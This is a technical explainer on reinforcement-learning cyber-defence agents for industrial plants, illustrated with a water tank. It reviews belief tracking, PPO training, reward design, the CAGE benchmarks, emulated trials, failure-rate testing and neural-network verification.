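Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 0.2 probability that the workstation has already been exploited, and that an intruder who hasn't yet exploited it has a 0.25 probability of doing so in the next step. Before looking at the traffic, the agent raises its estimate to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. It then detects a burst of packets that occurs in 60 per cent of steps on an exploited machine and in 20 per cent on a clean one. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for "exploited" and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for "clean", so the new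 probability of exploitation is 0.24/0.36, or about 0.67. The assumption about the intruder accounts for nearly half of the rise from 0.2 to 0.67.

Finding Z is the hard part. Three machines with five states each and two processes with two states each give 5³ × 2² = 500 combinations. The model also records which of 15 possible actions the intruder took last, which brings the total to 7,500 states. With seven defensive actions, there are 52,500 cases to measure. Le and Stadler estimate that each case needs about 2,000 observations, or roughly 100 million in all. Recording them at 30 seconds each would take about a century.

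They collected 40,000 observations in 14 days on an emulated copy of the plant that ran PLC software and real network protocols. To work with this limited data, they assumed that packet counts depend only on what the intruder is doing in that step. With at most 15 possible actions, they had an average of about 2,700 observations per action, which is enough by their own standard. But in this simplified model, an intruder who controls a machine and does nothing produces the same traffic as no intruder. The model also ignores the traffic that a reset causes, such as the messages that pass a PLC's new address to other machines.

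Even when Z is known, an exact update has to consider every pair of old and new states, some 56 million pairs, at every step of training. A particle filter avoids this by keeping a limited number of guesses about the true state, 500 in the water plant. *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (Le and Stadler, 2025) describes the procedure for CAGE-2, a widely used simulated company network with about 10³⁹ possible states. The filter picks an old guess at random, runs it one step forward in the simulator with the action the agent took, and compares the simulated observation with the real one. If they match, it keeps the new guess, and it repeats the process until it has a full set.

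On CAGE-2, the resulting agent scored −11.56 against an attacker that explores the network, while the leader of the public ranking had scored −16.6. The gap was smaller against an attacker that heads straight for its target, with −12.82 for the agent and −13.76 for the leader. The CAGE-2 agent's policy received a single guess, drawn at random. The water-plant agent's policy receives the share of guesses in each state, for every machine and tank, so it can distinguish a near-certain intrusion from an even chance of one. If the workstation is exploited in 150 of the 500 guesses and inspected in 250, the belief is 0.3 exploited and 0.5 inspected.

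### From a belief to a decision

Le and Stadler compare their agents with a threshold strategy that uses a belief but no learned policy. It multiplies the probability of each state by that state's cost and resets the machine if the total exceeds the cost of a reset. (It checks the tanks first, and resets only one thing per step.) With the belief above, the expected cost of the workstation's state is

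0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3.5 = 2.2

which is more than the 2 points for a reset, so the strategy resets the workstation. Small changes to the costs or the belief reverse the decision.

| Case | Expected cost of one step | Cost of a reset | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.2 | 2 | Reset |
| A reset costs 3 | 2.2 | 3 | Wait |
| An inspected machine costs 2.5 | 1.7 | 2 | Wait |
| Original costs, certainly exploited but not inspected | 1.5 | 2 | Wait |

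In the last row, an intruder certainly controls the workstation, but the strategy leaves them there because it counts only the next step's penalty. Waiting two steps would add 3 penalty points, more than the 2 for a reset, and would bring the intruder closer to the tanks. A policy trained on the total penalty over 100 steps can learn to reset early. The penalties are judgements about how much an outage matters compared with an intrusion, and a plant's owner should check them before anyone trains an agent on them.

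### Training with PPO

Le and Stadler train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* introduced in 2017. PPO uses two neural networks. The policy network turns the belief into a probability for each of the seven actions, and the critic predicts the total cost still to come. In each round, the program plays 100 simulated episodes with the current policy and compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. The difference is the action's advantage, A, which is positive if the result was better than predicted. The program uses A to adjust the action's probability.

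Too large an adjustment is risky, because the episodes show how the old policy fared and a very different policy would meet situations they don't cover. PPO therefore takes the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximises the average of

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

over the recorded actions, where "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the old policy reset the workstation with probability 0.10 in some situation, and the reset turned out well, with A = 4. Raising the probability to 0.12 lifts the expression from 4 to 4.8. Raising it to 0.15 still gives 4.8, so this action gives the program no reason to go further in this round. If later rounds agree, the probability can still climb a long way.

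A full training run has 500 rounds of 100 episodes with 100 steps each, or 5 million steps. At 30 seconds a step, training on the emulated plant would take almost five years. In the simulator, the agents reached a stable policy in about an hour on a laptop processor.

### Results against three attackers

Le and Stadler used three scripted attackers. The opportunistic attacker takes the shortest path to a tank, the explorative one surveys the machines first, and the adaptive one avoids whatever the defending agent has just reset. In simulation, the agent with the particle filter performed almost as well as an idealised agent that could see the true state and the intruder's actions. It had lower costs than the threshold strategy against all three attackers, and lower costs than two agents that received raw packet counts instead of a belief. Of those two, the one given the last four readings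 tended to do worse than the one given only the latest, so adding history did not make up for the lack of an attack model.

On the emulated plant, the particle-filter agent again beat the two raw-count agents and stayed close to the idealised one. Its costs differed between emulation and simulation, which Le and Stadler had expected because the simulator only approximates the emulated plant. They show these comparisons in graphs, without a table of costs. They ran only 20 emulated episodes for each pairing of agent and attacker, about 17 hours of operation, which is too little to show how often the agent makes rare mistakes.

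A plant could use the belief without the agent. Pogorelec points out that a screen showing the probability that each machine is exploited needs no reinforcement learning. The screen also wouldn't restart anything, so it would fit the lowest level of authority.

### What the model leaves out

Pogorelec also identifies the main limitation, which is that the filter moves its guesses forward using a model of the attacker. A real intruder may not fit that model. For example, someone who logs in to the workstation with a stolen password, without scanning it first, takes a path that the model doesn't contain. None of the 500 guesses can follow that path, so the estimated risk may stay low while the intruder works.

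Scripted attackers are common in this research, sometimes for good reason. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues trained agents to protect a convoy of military vehicles. They used a scripted attacker, varying its timing and starting point, because an attacker that learned alongside the defenders might have led both sides to specialise in beating each other.

Le and Stadler did not study whether their agent works on other networks or against other types of attack. They assume that every action takes effect immediately, so a reset tank process is back to normal by the next step, although restarting the sample tank takes as long as ten of their steps. They plan to add safety constraints in a later trial on an industrial testbed.

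### An earlier agent for a larger plant

Five years earlier, Mern, Hatch and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems*, simulated a much larger network, with 25 workstations, 3 servers, 5 local operator displays and 50 PLCs. Their intruder spends months preparing, so each step lasts an hour and an episode can run for 5,000 steps, or nearly seven months. The main part of the reward is 1 point per step, less 0.05 for each disrupted PLC and 0.1 for each destroyed one. A smaller part penalises disruption the defender causes.

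Computing an exact belief over the whole network was infeasible, so Mern and colleagues tracked each machine separately and represented the rest of the network only by summary figures, such as the number of compromised machines. They learned the probabilities from 1,000 simulated attacks. The policy network applies the same weights to every machine of a given type, so a larger plant does not require more weights. The table gives averages over 100 test attacks.

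| Defender | PLCs offline at the end | Disruption caused per step | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 0 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Playbook of fixed responses | 0 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Expert rules acting on the belief | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Random actions | 0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Even random actions kept every PLC running, so the learned agent's main advantage in this test was causing less disruption. The expert rules used the same belief tracker as the learned agent and still lost 5.6 of the 50 PLCs. A good belief therefore isn't enough if the rule that acts on it is poor. The same applies to an operator watching a screen of probabilities.

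The agent performed better than the playbook when the attacker changed. Against a faster, less cautious intruder, the playbook ended with an average of 0.45 PLCs offline and the agent with none. When Mern and colleagues made the intruder better at hiding, both defenders eventually failed, but the playbook failed sooner. Neither would protect the sample tank in time, because an intruder can flood it in five minutes and both defenders act once an hour.

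### Easier lessons and forbidden actions

Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*, built IPMSRL, a simulator of the control system for a ship's propulsion and chilled water. A defender can contain an infected device, which stops the infection from spreading but takes the device out of service. The defender can then remove the infection and restore the device. Two agents shared this work. With a win scored as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, their average score was 0.996 when alerts had a 90 per cent chance of getting through, 0.977 at 75 per cent and 0.791 at 50 per cent.

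These tests included no false alarms. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) added them, along with delayed alerts. In its hardest setting, each device has a 3 per cent chance of a false alarm at every step, a quarter of real alerts fail, and so do a quarter of the defender's actions. A single agent trained with ordinary PPO did worse there than a short list of rules the researchers wrote with a security expert.

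One remedy tried was curriculum learning, which starts the agent on an easy version of the task and moves it to harder ones. The other was action masking, which removes actions that make no sense at that moment, such as eradicating an infection on a device with no alert or recovering a device that has not been contained. Before the policy's scores become probabilities, the program adds a large negative number to the score of each masked action, which reduces its probability almost to zero.

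| Defender | Average reward in the hardest setting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −2.791 |
| Hand-written rules | −1.895 |
| PPO with masking | −0.743 |
| PPO with a curriculum | −0.569 |
| PPO with both | 0.137 |

The hand-written rules did better than PPO with masking in the other settings, scoring 0.988 against 0.977 in the easy setting and 0.883 against 0.816 in the medium one. PPO did better when the alerts were least reliable, probably because the rules cannot distinguish false alarms from real ones. A plant with few false alarms may do as well with a short set of rules, which is also far easier to check.

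Wilson and colleagues note that the masks used in training must stay in place when the agent goes into service. They left safety rules for later work, but a mask suits the tank well because it would remove the PLC restart whenever the level is below 2.25 metres. Unlike a penalty, a mask works from the first step of training. It needs a trustworthy level reading. It runs in the same software as the policy, so engineers may want a separate shield to repeat the check.

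### What the reward should pay for

Designers often add points for intermediate achievements to speed up training. In IPMSRL, Wilson and colleagues found that agents rewarded only for the state of the network won almost every episode but took about ten steps. Agents also scored on their actions and on the final result needed about three. Mern and colleagues report that their agent could not learn a useful policy without extra points for securing compromised machines. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes asking a language model for a reward table that would make a defender more "proactive", then testing the result against ordinary, stealthy and aggressive attackers.

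Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found that detailed rewards can produce worse defending agents. They trained agents with several reward functions, 25 times for each setup, and scored them all by the number of machines compromised. This score includes machines that the attacker takes and the defender restores within a single step, which the usual rewards miss. In a simple simulator called Yawning Titan, the best reward was +1 for a step with no machine compromised, −1 for a step with every machine compromised, and 0 otherwise. Agents trained with it had an average of 2.0 machines compromised, compared with 6.2 for a typical detailed reward. Agents penalised only when every machine was compromised did worst, with an average of 10.3, because they receive less feedback as they improve.

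The advantage was smaller in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE-2, where a simple reward led to 1.29 compromised machines and the standard one to 1.41. Some other results are worse for an industrial plant, as agents with the simple reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03 for the standard reward. In the worst 5 per cent of test runs, they averaged 3.1 compromised machines, compared with 2.0 for the standard reward. Bates and colleagues still consider the simple reward better aligned with network security, because it kept most intrusions to ordinary users' machines. A water works would have the opposite priority, so its reward should depend on the tank level, for instance giving +1 only if the level is safe and no intruder controls a supervisory machine.

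These findings conflict less than they seem to. The simple rewards work partly because each episode starts with a clean network, so the agent earns points from the beginning. Mern and colleagues add extra points based on changes in the number of compromised machines, and extra points of that kind don't change the best policy if they are constructed correctly.

The order of moves also affected the results. In Yawning Titan, agents with the best reward averaged 0.9 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first, and 4.5 when the order varied and the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row. Real intruders don't take turns, so Bates and colleagues recommend randomizing the order by default in tests.

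### Fitting a trained agent to operators' priorities

A reward fixes the priorities before training, but operators may want to change them during an incident. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tried three ways to make an agent protect particular servers in a modified CAGE-2. They could retrain the agent with a bonus for protecting the servers. Alternatively, they could leave the trained policy alone and blend its action probabilities with those of a simple policy that favours the servers:

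π = (1 − α) × π(trained) + α × π(priority)

With α = 0 the agent behaves as trained, and with α = 1 it follows only the new priority. The adaptive version switches α from 0 to 1 while an attack affects one of the servers. The table shows the results when the priority was to keep the servers available. The original reward doesn't cover these servers, and values closer to zero are better. Damage is a weighted score in which 0 is best.

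| Method | Original reward, 16 machines | Damage, 16 machines | Original reward, 46 machines | Damage, 46 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent, unchanged | −588 | 0.61 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
| Retrained with a large bonus | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,974 | 0.48 |
| Priority only (α = 1) | −5,492 | 0.09 | −29,726 | 0.08 |
| Adaptive switching | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 | 0.08 |

Retraining worked best on the small network and largely failed on the larger one, possibly because the bonus became too rare to learn from. Adaptive switching kept protecting the servers, but on the larger network the losses elsewhere were more than five times those of the unchanged agent. Adaptive switching also reacts one step late, after the attacker has affected a server.

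Blending policies works better for preferences than for safety rules. Suppose the trained policy would restart the tank's PLC at low water with probability 0.4, and the priority policy would never restart it. With α = 0.5, the agent still restarts it with probability 0.2 at each low-water step. To enforce the 2.25-metre rule, the plant needs a mask or shield that removes the action.

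## Test the agent in simulators and on emulated plants

An agent that cannot restart the PLC at low water can still miss an intruder, or shut down a machine that nobody has attacked. Engineers look for such mistakes by testing the agent in a series of settings, from a simulation to real equipment. Each step adds behaviour that the previous one left out, and usually makes each test slower and more expensive.

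### From simulation to real equipment

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes four systems that a British defence research programme built at different levels of detail. Yawning Titan, where Bates and colleagues compared reward functions, is a simple, abstract simulator. PrimAITE is also a simulator, but it includes the information that machines need to exchange and their normal patterns of use. Imaginary Yak emulates a network on virtual machines, and PalisAIDE combines virtual machines with physical hardware. The programme had some success in moving an agent from PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, but the move took a lot of engineering.

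Engineers can also run hardware-in-the-loop tests. For the sample tank, they would connect a real PLC to a computer that calculates the water level and sends the PLC the same signal as the real sensor would.

| Setting | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract simulator | Poor strategies, over millions of steps | Real alerts, software and timing |
| Detailed simulator | Trouble with false alarms, users and slow actions | Anything its designers left out |
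| Emulated network | Failed commands, late alerts, unexpected side effects | How physical devices behave |
| Hardware in the loop | Real restart times and what the PLC's outputs do | Faults in valves, pipes and sensors |
| Isolated real equipment | Sticking valves, drifting sensors | Extremes too dangerous to try, and the rest of the plant |

If the designer of a simulator enters five minutes for a PLC restart, every simulated restart takes five minutes, and running a million episodes will not show that the figure is wrong. An engineer can time the real restart by testing with hardware in the loop. If it takes eight minutes, the level can fall by 8 × 0.25 = 2 metres, and the lowest safe starting level rises from 2.25 to 3 metres.

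Hicks and colleagues base their advice on a November 2025 workshop of 25 experts. They divide the difference between a simulator and a real network into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The modelling gap arises when designers turn a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A perfect copy of the plant would close only the virtualisation gap. As an example of the modelling gap, some simulators show the agent directly which machines an intruder controls. Participants called these "magic" observations, because no real monitoring tool can supply them.

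They recommend building observations from the monitoring tools the defender will have, letting actions take different lengths of time, and making attackers vary and adapt. Designers should check a simple simulator against an emulated or real network early on, because adding detail can make a simulator slower without making it more accurate. To evaluate an agent, researchers should repeat the training with different random seeds and measure both the reward and what happened to the network, such as which machines the attacker reached. This is expert opinion, but two later studies, one of a benchmark and one of an emulated network, support much of it.

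### The CAGE challenges

Most researchers compare defending agents on the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions run by defence researchers from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Le and Stadler used CAGE-2 to develop their particle filter. CAGE-4, from 2024, has a team of five defending agents.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes the simulated network, which five agents defend. Four of them each defend one subnet in two deployed military networks, and the fifth defends three subnets for headquarters and public services. Each subnet has up to 16 machines. The intruder starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends. Simulated staff use the machines, and the alerts include false alarms and miss some attacks. An agent can analyse a machine (two time steps), set up a decoy on it (two),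 remove malicious software (three) or restore the machine to a known good state (five). It can also block traffic between zones. The team loses points when staff cannot work or when the intruder damages a service.

CAGE 4 models an office-type military network. Some of its services count as operational technology, but it doesn't model tanks, valves or any physical process. A good score may therefore show that a training method copes with false alarms and slow actions, but not that an agent can detect when restarting a PLC would empty a tank.

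### What a CAGE 4 score measures

Rice, Park and Kwasinski audited the CAGE 4 benchmark in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (November 2026). They write that they know of no defender in production use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning, so the evidence for such agents comes almost entirely from simulators and small emulated networks.

KEEP and H-MARL Expert are the two agents whose makers released both code and trained networks. Tests closely reproduced their published scores, but there are problems with interpreting those scores. KEEP scored −191.34 against a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert scored −131.34 against a published −129.53. A team that does nothing scores about −6,593.

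While an agent is restoring a machine, the simulator ignores any new order to that agent and gives no error message. If the ignored order was another restore, the team still loses a point. The benchmark's published reward tables omit this penalty, and the standard observations do not show whether an agent is busy. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the problem with their own checks. The table shows the results when the auditors switched off those checks, and when they replaced the usual attacker with a more damaging one.

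| Test, over 100 episodes | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Check for busy agents switched off | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| More damaging attacker | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

H-MARL Expert lost 146 points in the second test even though the simulator carried out exactly the same actions in all 100 episodes. The penalty for ordering restores also explains most of H-MARL Expert's lead over the other agent in the standard test. Of the 50.89-point lead, 40.3 points come from ordering fewer restores.

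Chance affects the scores too. KEEP draws each action at random from its policy's probabilities. The official test script fixes the random numbers for the network but not for these draws, which account for 88.9 per cent of the variation between KEEP's episodes. Runs of the same agent on the same 100 episodes differed by up to 14.9 points. The top two entries on the public leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, so their order may be luck. When KEEP always took its most probable action, its score fell to −552.22. Scores are often published without saying whether the agent drew its actions at random or always took the most probable one.

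The auditors also found faults in KEEP's training program, which starts every episode from the same network layout and learns from only 5 of every 25 episodes it generates. They repaired the layout fault, seeded the random numbers and trained three new agents, which scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. One good agent is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure will produce another, and operators who retrain an agent should test the new one from the beginning.

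Rice and colleagues then checked the leaderboard and the comparison tables in four papers from 2026. None of these five sources fully identified the trained agent, the sampling method, the scoring rule and the attacker. One paper compared its system of seven defenders with systems that had the standard five. It also compared its agents with a weaker variant of H-MARL, which had scored −181.62. Its agents scored −131.6 and −146.2, better than that variant but slightly worse than H-MARL Expert.

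The ignored orders also matter for human oversight. The auditors added a supervisor, a simple program that sees the true state of the network and orders restores. Against the more damaging attacker, only 60.5 per cent of its orders to KEEP and 35.8 per cent of its orders to H-MARL Expert took effect. When the supervisor waited until the agent was free, the scores improved by 172.7 points for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL Expert. An operator at a water works could have the same problem if the display accepts a command that the agent then drops. The display should therefore confirm that the command ran.

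### A trial on 37 virtual machines

Emulation reveals problems that CAGE 4 cannot. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a cyber range, an emulated network for security exercises, at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. This was also an office network, with 37 virtual machines running an organisation's maintenance, purchasing and payroll systems. Over 134 two-hour episodes, an automated attack tool either headed straight for the payroll server or explored more widely.

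The defender received new alerts every 30 seconds and could switch a machine off or block its traffic with other subnets. It incurred a penalty for each machine the attacker held and each machine it had taken out of service. The researchers trained two agents in a simulator over 2 million steps. One received perfect alerts, while the other had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 1 per cent chance of a missed alert for each type of attack step. They compared these agents with a fixed rule that acted on every alert, an agent that did nothing, and five people experienced in reading security logs. The table gives average penalties with simulated staff at work.

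| Defender | Total cost, exploring attacker | Total cost, direct attacker | Part caused by the defender, direct attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
| Learned with perfect alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Learned with imperfect alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 | 815 |

The agent that learned with perfect alerts did worse than the fixed rule in both cases. On the cyber range, false alarms had a rate of 3.3 per cent for each type of attack step while staff were working, and this agent reacted to too many of them. Even a little noise in training helped a great deal. But the better agent's results against the exploring attacker varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4,745.

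Against the direct attacker, doing nothing cost less than any automated defence, though this result depends on the chosen costs. By the figures in the table, damage from the attack would have to be weighted about 3.4 times as heavily before the better agent beat doing nothing. Every test should therefore include a do-nothing agent.

The human operators did best because they ignored most false alarms. However, there were only five of them, and they were already at their screens when the attack began, whereas the night operator at the water works needs 20 minutes to reach a screen.

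Nyberg and colleagues also list what went wrong during the trial:

- For several rounds the attack tool barely worked, and the researchers credited the defenders with stopping it. They noticed only when the do-nothing agent did just as well. After that, they started each day with an undefended run.
- The first version of the blocking action also cut off the machine's alerts, so the agent could no longer see what was happening there.
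- Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the agent assumed that they had worked.
- Simulated staff switched machines back on after the agent had switched them off, until the researchers removed that ability.
- A monitoring program was missing from the attacker's entry machine throughout the trial, so no defender could see or isolate it.

A simulator would show these faults only if its designer had thought of them. The second fault could easily occur at the water works, where isolating the tank's PLC may also cut off the level reading the agent needs before a restart.

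### Moving to another simulator, network or layout

A policy can fail in a new setting simply because the inputs mean something different. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) measured this in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*. They trained attacking agents in one simulator and ran them in others without retraining, with observations and actions translated into a common format. An agent that won 99.1 per cent of episodes in its original simulator won 47.4 per cent in a similar one and none in a third.

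They then trained an encoder, a small neural network that makes the inputs from two simulators look alike. With the encoder, the agent won all 20 test episodes in the third simulator. It won 45.2 per cent in the similar simulator, no better than before, and its score in the original simulator dropped to 60.5 per cent. These agents were attackers, so the percentages don't carry over to defenders. But the results show that a nearly perfect score in one simulator may do little to predict performance in another, let alone in a plant.

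Another option is to skip the simulator. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a defender that learns directly on an emulated office network with real software and simulated users. It builds a predictive model from what it observes and trains mostly on that model's predictions, so it needs less time on the network. Skipping the simulator avoids the transfer from simulator to emulated network, but the defender must still transfer from the emulated network to a real one.

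Changes of layout cause a different problem, because an ordinary policy network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs and must be retrained when a machine is added. Dudman and Bull avoid this by representing the computer network as a graph and condensing it into a summary of fixed size. The policy chooses a general action, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a separate program uses the alerts to find that host. They deployed copies of a single agent across CAGE 4's subnets, which differ in size and layout. These agents defended about as well as ordinary PPO agents and used their actions more efficiently.

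The agents on the Swedish cyber range also work from a graph. Randomly removing machines from a group of three did not significantly change their results. Both tests varied one familiar network, and neither moved the agent to a different organisation's network. Industrial plants are harder still, because two PLCs with identical alerts are not interchangeable if one controls a full tank and the other a nearly empty one. A graph for the water works would have to include the water levels.

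### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of all episodes, and that the episodes are independent. The probability of n episodes without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails in a fraction p of episodes has a probability of (1 − p)^n of completing n independent episodes without a failure. If it fails 14 per cent of the time, it will pass a 20-episode test about once in twenty attempts. A clean 20-episode test therefore gives 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the limit for other numbers of episodes, which is close to 3/n for long tests.

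| Episodes without a failure | Failure rate ruled out, at 95% confidence | Time at 50 minutes an episode |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Above 14% | 17 hours |
| 29 | Above 10% | 1 day |
| 299 | Above 1% | 10 days |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% | 104 days |

The earlier risk calculation for the tank assumed that an agent stops nine attacks in ten. Showing this takes 29 episodes without a failure, so even a perfect record in Le and Stadler's 20 emulated episodes against one attacker would not have been enough. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 299 episodes if none fails and 473 if one does. The team has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because continuing until the results look good makes the stated confidence too high. Running ten copies of the emulated plant in parallel would cut the testing time from 104 days to about ten.

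Attack episodes also provide little evidence about harm during quiet periods. The tank's risk budget allowed a learned controller to cause at most one excursion in ten years. Showing this from clean operation alone would take about 30 years. A simple simulator can run 30 years in hours, as about 16 million one-minute steps, but the result applies only to the simulated tank.

### Why the real failure rate may be higher

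The table assumes that every episode brings new information. Rice and colleagues found that when KEEP's own test script runs 100 episodes on 12 parallel workers, it uses at most 12 different scenarios. If the repeats add nothing, a test with no failures rules out only failure rates above 22 per cent, instead of 3 per cent. Emulated tests carry a similar risk because they often start each episode from the same saved copy of the network. A fault that depends on last month's software update will then appear in every episode or in none.

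The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. KEEP lost about six times as many points to the more damaging attacker as to the usual one, and on the Swedish cyber range the attacker's strategy affected results more than any other factor the researchers varied. If an agent fails only when someone logs in with a stolen password during a display reset, random tests may almost never produce that combination, but a real intruder can search for it and, after finding it, make the agent fail every time. The 299 clean episodes therefore support only the claim that this version of the agent fails less than 1 per cent of the time against this attacker on this network.

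### Finding rare failures

Rare-event sampling estimates small failure rates with fewer runs. One form, importance sampling, makes a rare cause more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose the tank's level sensor freezes in one episode in 1,000, and the tank overflows in half of those. The overflow rate is 0.0005, so ordinary testing produces one overflow in 2,000 episodes on average. If the simulator freezes the sensor in half of all episodes instead, 1,000 episodes should produce about 250 overflows. Each counts for only 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of an overflow, which gives

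250 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0005

Splitting is useful when no single rare cause stands out. The tester runs 1,000 episodes and saves the simulator state when the water reaches 3 metres, which happens in perhaps 100 of them, then starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states. If 100 of these reach 3.5 metres, and 50 of 1,000 further runs started at that level reach 4 metres and overflow, the estimated overflow rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The 3,000 partial runs produce 50 overflows to study, compared with one or two from 3,000 ordinary episodes.

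Both methods depend on the probabilities in the simulator. An intruder who freezes the sensor raises the probability of a freeze from 0.001 to 1, and the overflow rate rises to one in two.

Falsification searches for a single case that breaks a requirement, so it does not need those probabilities. It guides the search with a score for how close each run came to breaking the requirement. For the tank, the score can be the smallest distance between the level and either limit during the run. If the level ranges from 1.3 to 3.2 metres, the score is 0.3. The search program changes the starting level, the demand or the timing of an attack, keeps the changes that lower the score, and stops when the score falls below zero.

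*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applied this to conventional PLC code for a water tank. The code has four branches, so a 30-step run could follow any of 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) sequences. RampoNN calculates limits on the score for whole groups of sequences, discards the groups that cannot break the requirement, and searches the rest. This made the search up to 98.27 per cent faster. The violations it finds are genuine, but finding none does not prove that none exist. A neural policy has no short list of branches to group in this way, but a score-guided search works with any controller that runs in a simulator.

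Such a search could expose a gap in the 2.25-metre rule. Suppose the search can vary the age of the level reading and tries one that is a minute old. An intruder has shut the inlet and demand is at its highest, so when the agent receives a reading of 2.25 metres, the level has already fallen to 2.0 metres. The agent follows the rule and restarts the PLC, and the level falls to 0.75 metres. The engineers could then raise the threshold to 2.5 metres and reject any reading more than a minute old.

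## Prove that a learned controller keeps the process within limits

A proof, unlike a search for failures, covers every combination of conditions, including the levels between those tested, as long as its assumptions hold.

Some proofs about learned controllers cover the network alone and establish which outputs it can produce for a given set of inputs. Others cover the closed loop and establish which levels the tank can reach over time when the network sets the inflow. A proof of the first kind does not settle whether the tank stays within its limits. For example, even if a network is proven never to order an inflow above 0.6, a steady inflow of 0.6 at low demand takes the tank from 2.5 metres to the 4-metre limit in ten minutes.

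### What a network can output

Most of the work on verification deals with ReLU networks (ReLU stands for rectified linear unit). Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero if it is not. A simple policy for the sample tank needs only one such neuron:

u = max(0, 1.4 − 0.4h)

The inflow is 0.6 at 2 metres and 0.2 at 3 metres, and the valve is shut at 3.5 metres and above. Real policies have hundreds of neurons in several layers, but this one is enough to show the main difficulties.

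The simplest way to bound a network's outputs is to carry the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity through the calculation. For levels from 2 to 3 metres, 1.4 − 0.4h lies between 0.2 and 0.6. It is always positive, so the neuron's output is a linear function of the level over this range. For levels from 1 to 4 metres, it lies between −0.2 and 1.0, so the neuron is active at some levels and off at others.

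These interval bounds are fast to compute but often too wide, because they ignore how quantities depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output the level h, which lies between 2 and 3, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1.

Star sets preserve the dependence of the inflow on the level. A star set describes its points as a centre plus multiples of fixed directions, with linear inequalities that limit the multiples. The levels from 2 to 3 metres become 2.5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1, and the policy's inflow is then 0.4 − 0.2a. Both expressions contain the same a, so a later calculation cannot combine a high level with the inflow for a low one.

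When an exact method reaches an undecided neuron, it splits the star set into a part where the neuron is active and a part where it is off. For levels from 1 to 4 metres, the split falls at 3.5. Each further undecided neuron can double the number of parts, so 10 of them can produce 1,024 parts and 20 can produce over a million. Neurons that stay active or stay off across the whole input range need no split. The amount of computation therefore depends on the width of the input range as well as the size of the network. The general problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

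Branch-and-bound avoids many of the splits. The program first encloses each undecided neuron between straight lines. For tank levels h from 1 to 4 metres, the inflow is never above (4 − h)/3 and never below 1.4 − 0.4h. If these bounds prove the requirement, the program stops. Otherwise it splits one neuron or one input range, calculates new bounds for each part, and drops the parts it has proved safe.

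The tool α,β-CROWN works this way and won the latest yearly contest for such programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools, and networks with up to 138 million parameters. The largest networks classify images, and the tools typically check whether small changes to one picture can alter the result. Over such a small range of inputs, many neurons stay either on or off, which simplifies the check. A plant owner needs an answer for a wide range of operating conditions, so a much smaller network can be harder to verify.

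Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. One entrant, Agate, reported invalid counterexamples because of a late bug. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs on rounded numbers, so their results can differ close to a limit. The organisers therefore recompute every counterexample with a fixed reference program. A plant owner can take similar precautions by running a second tool and proving slightly tighter limits than the process needs.

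### Following the tank over time

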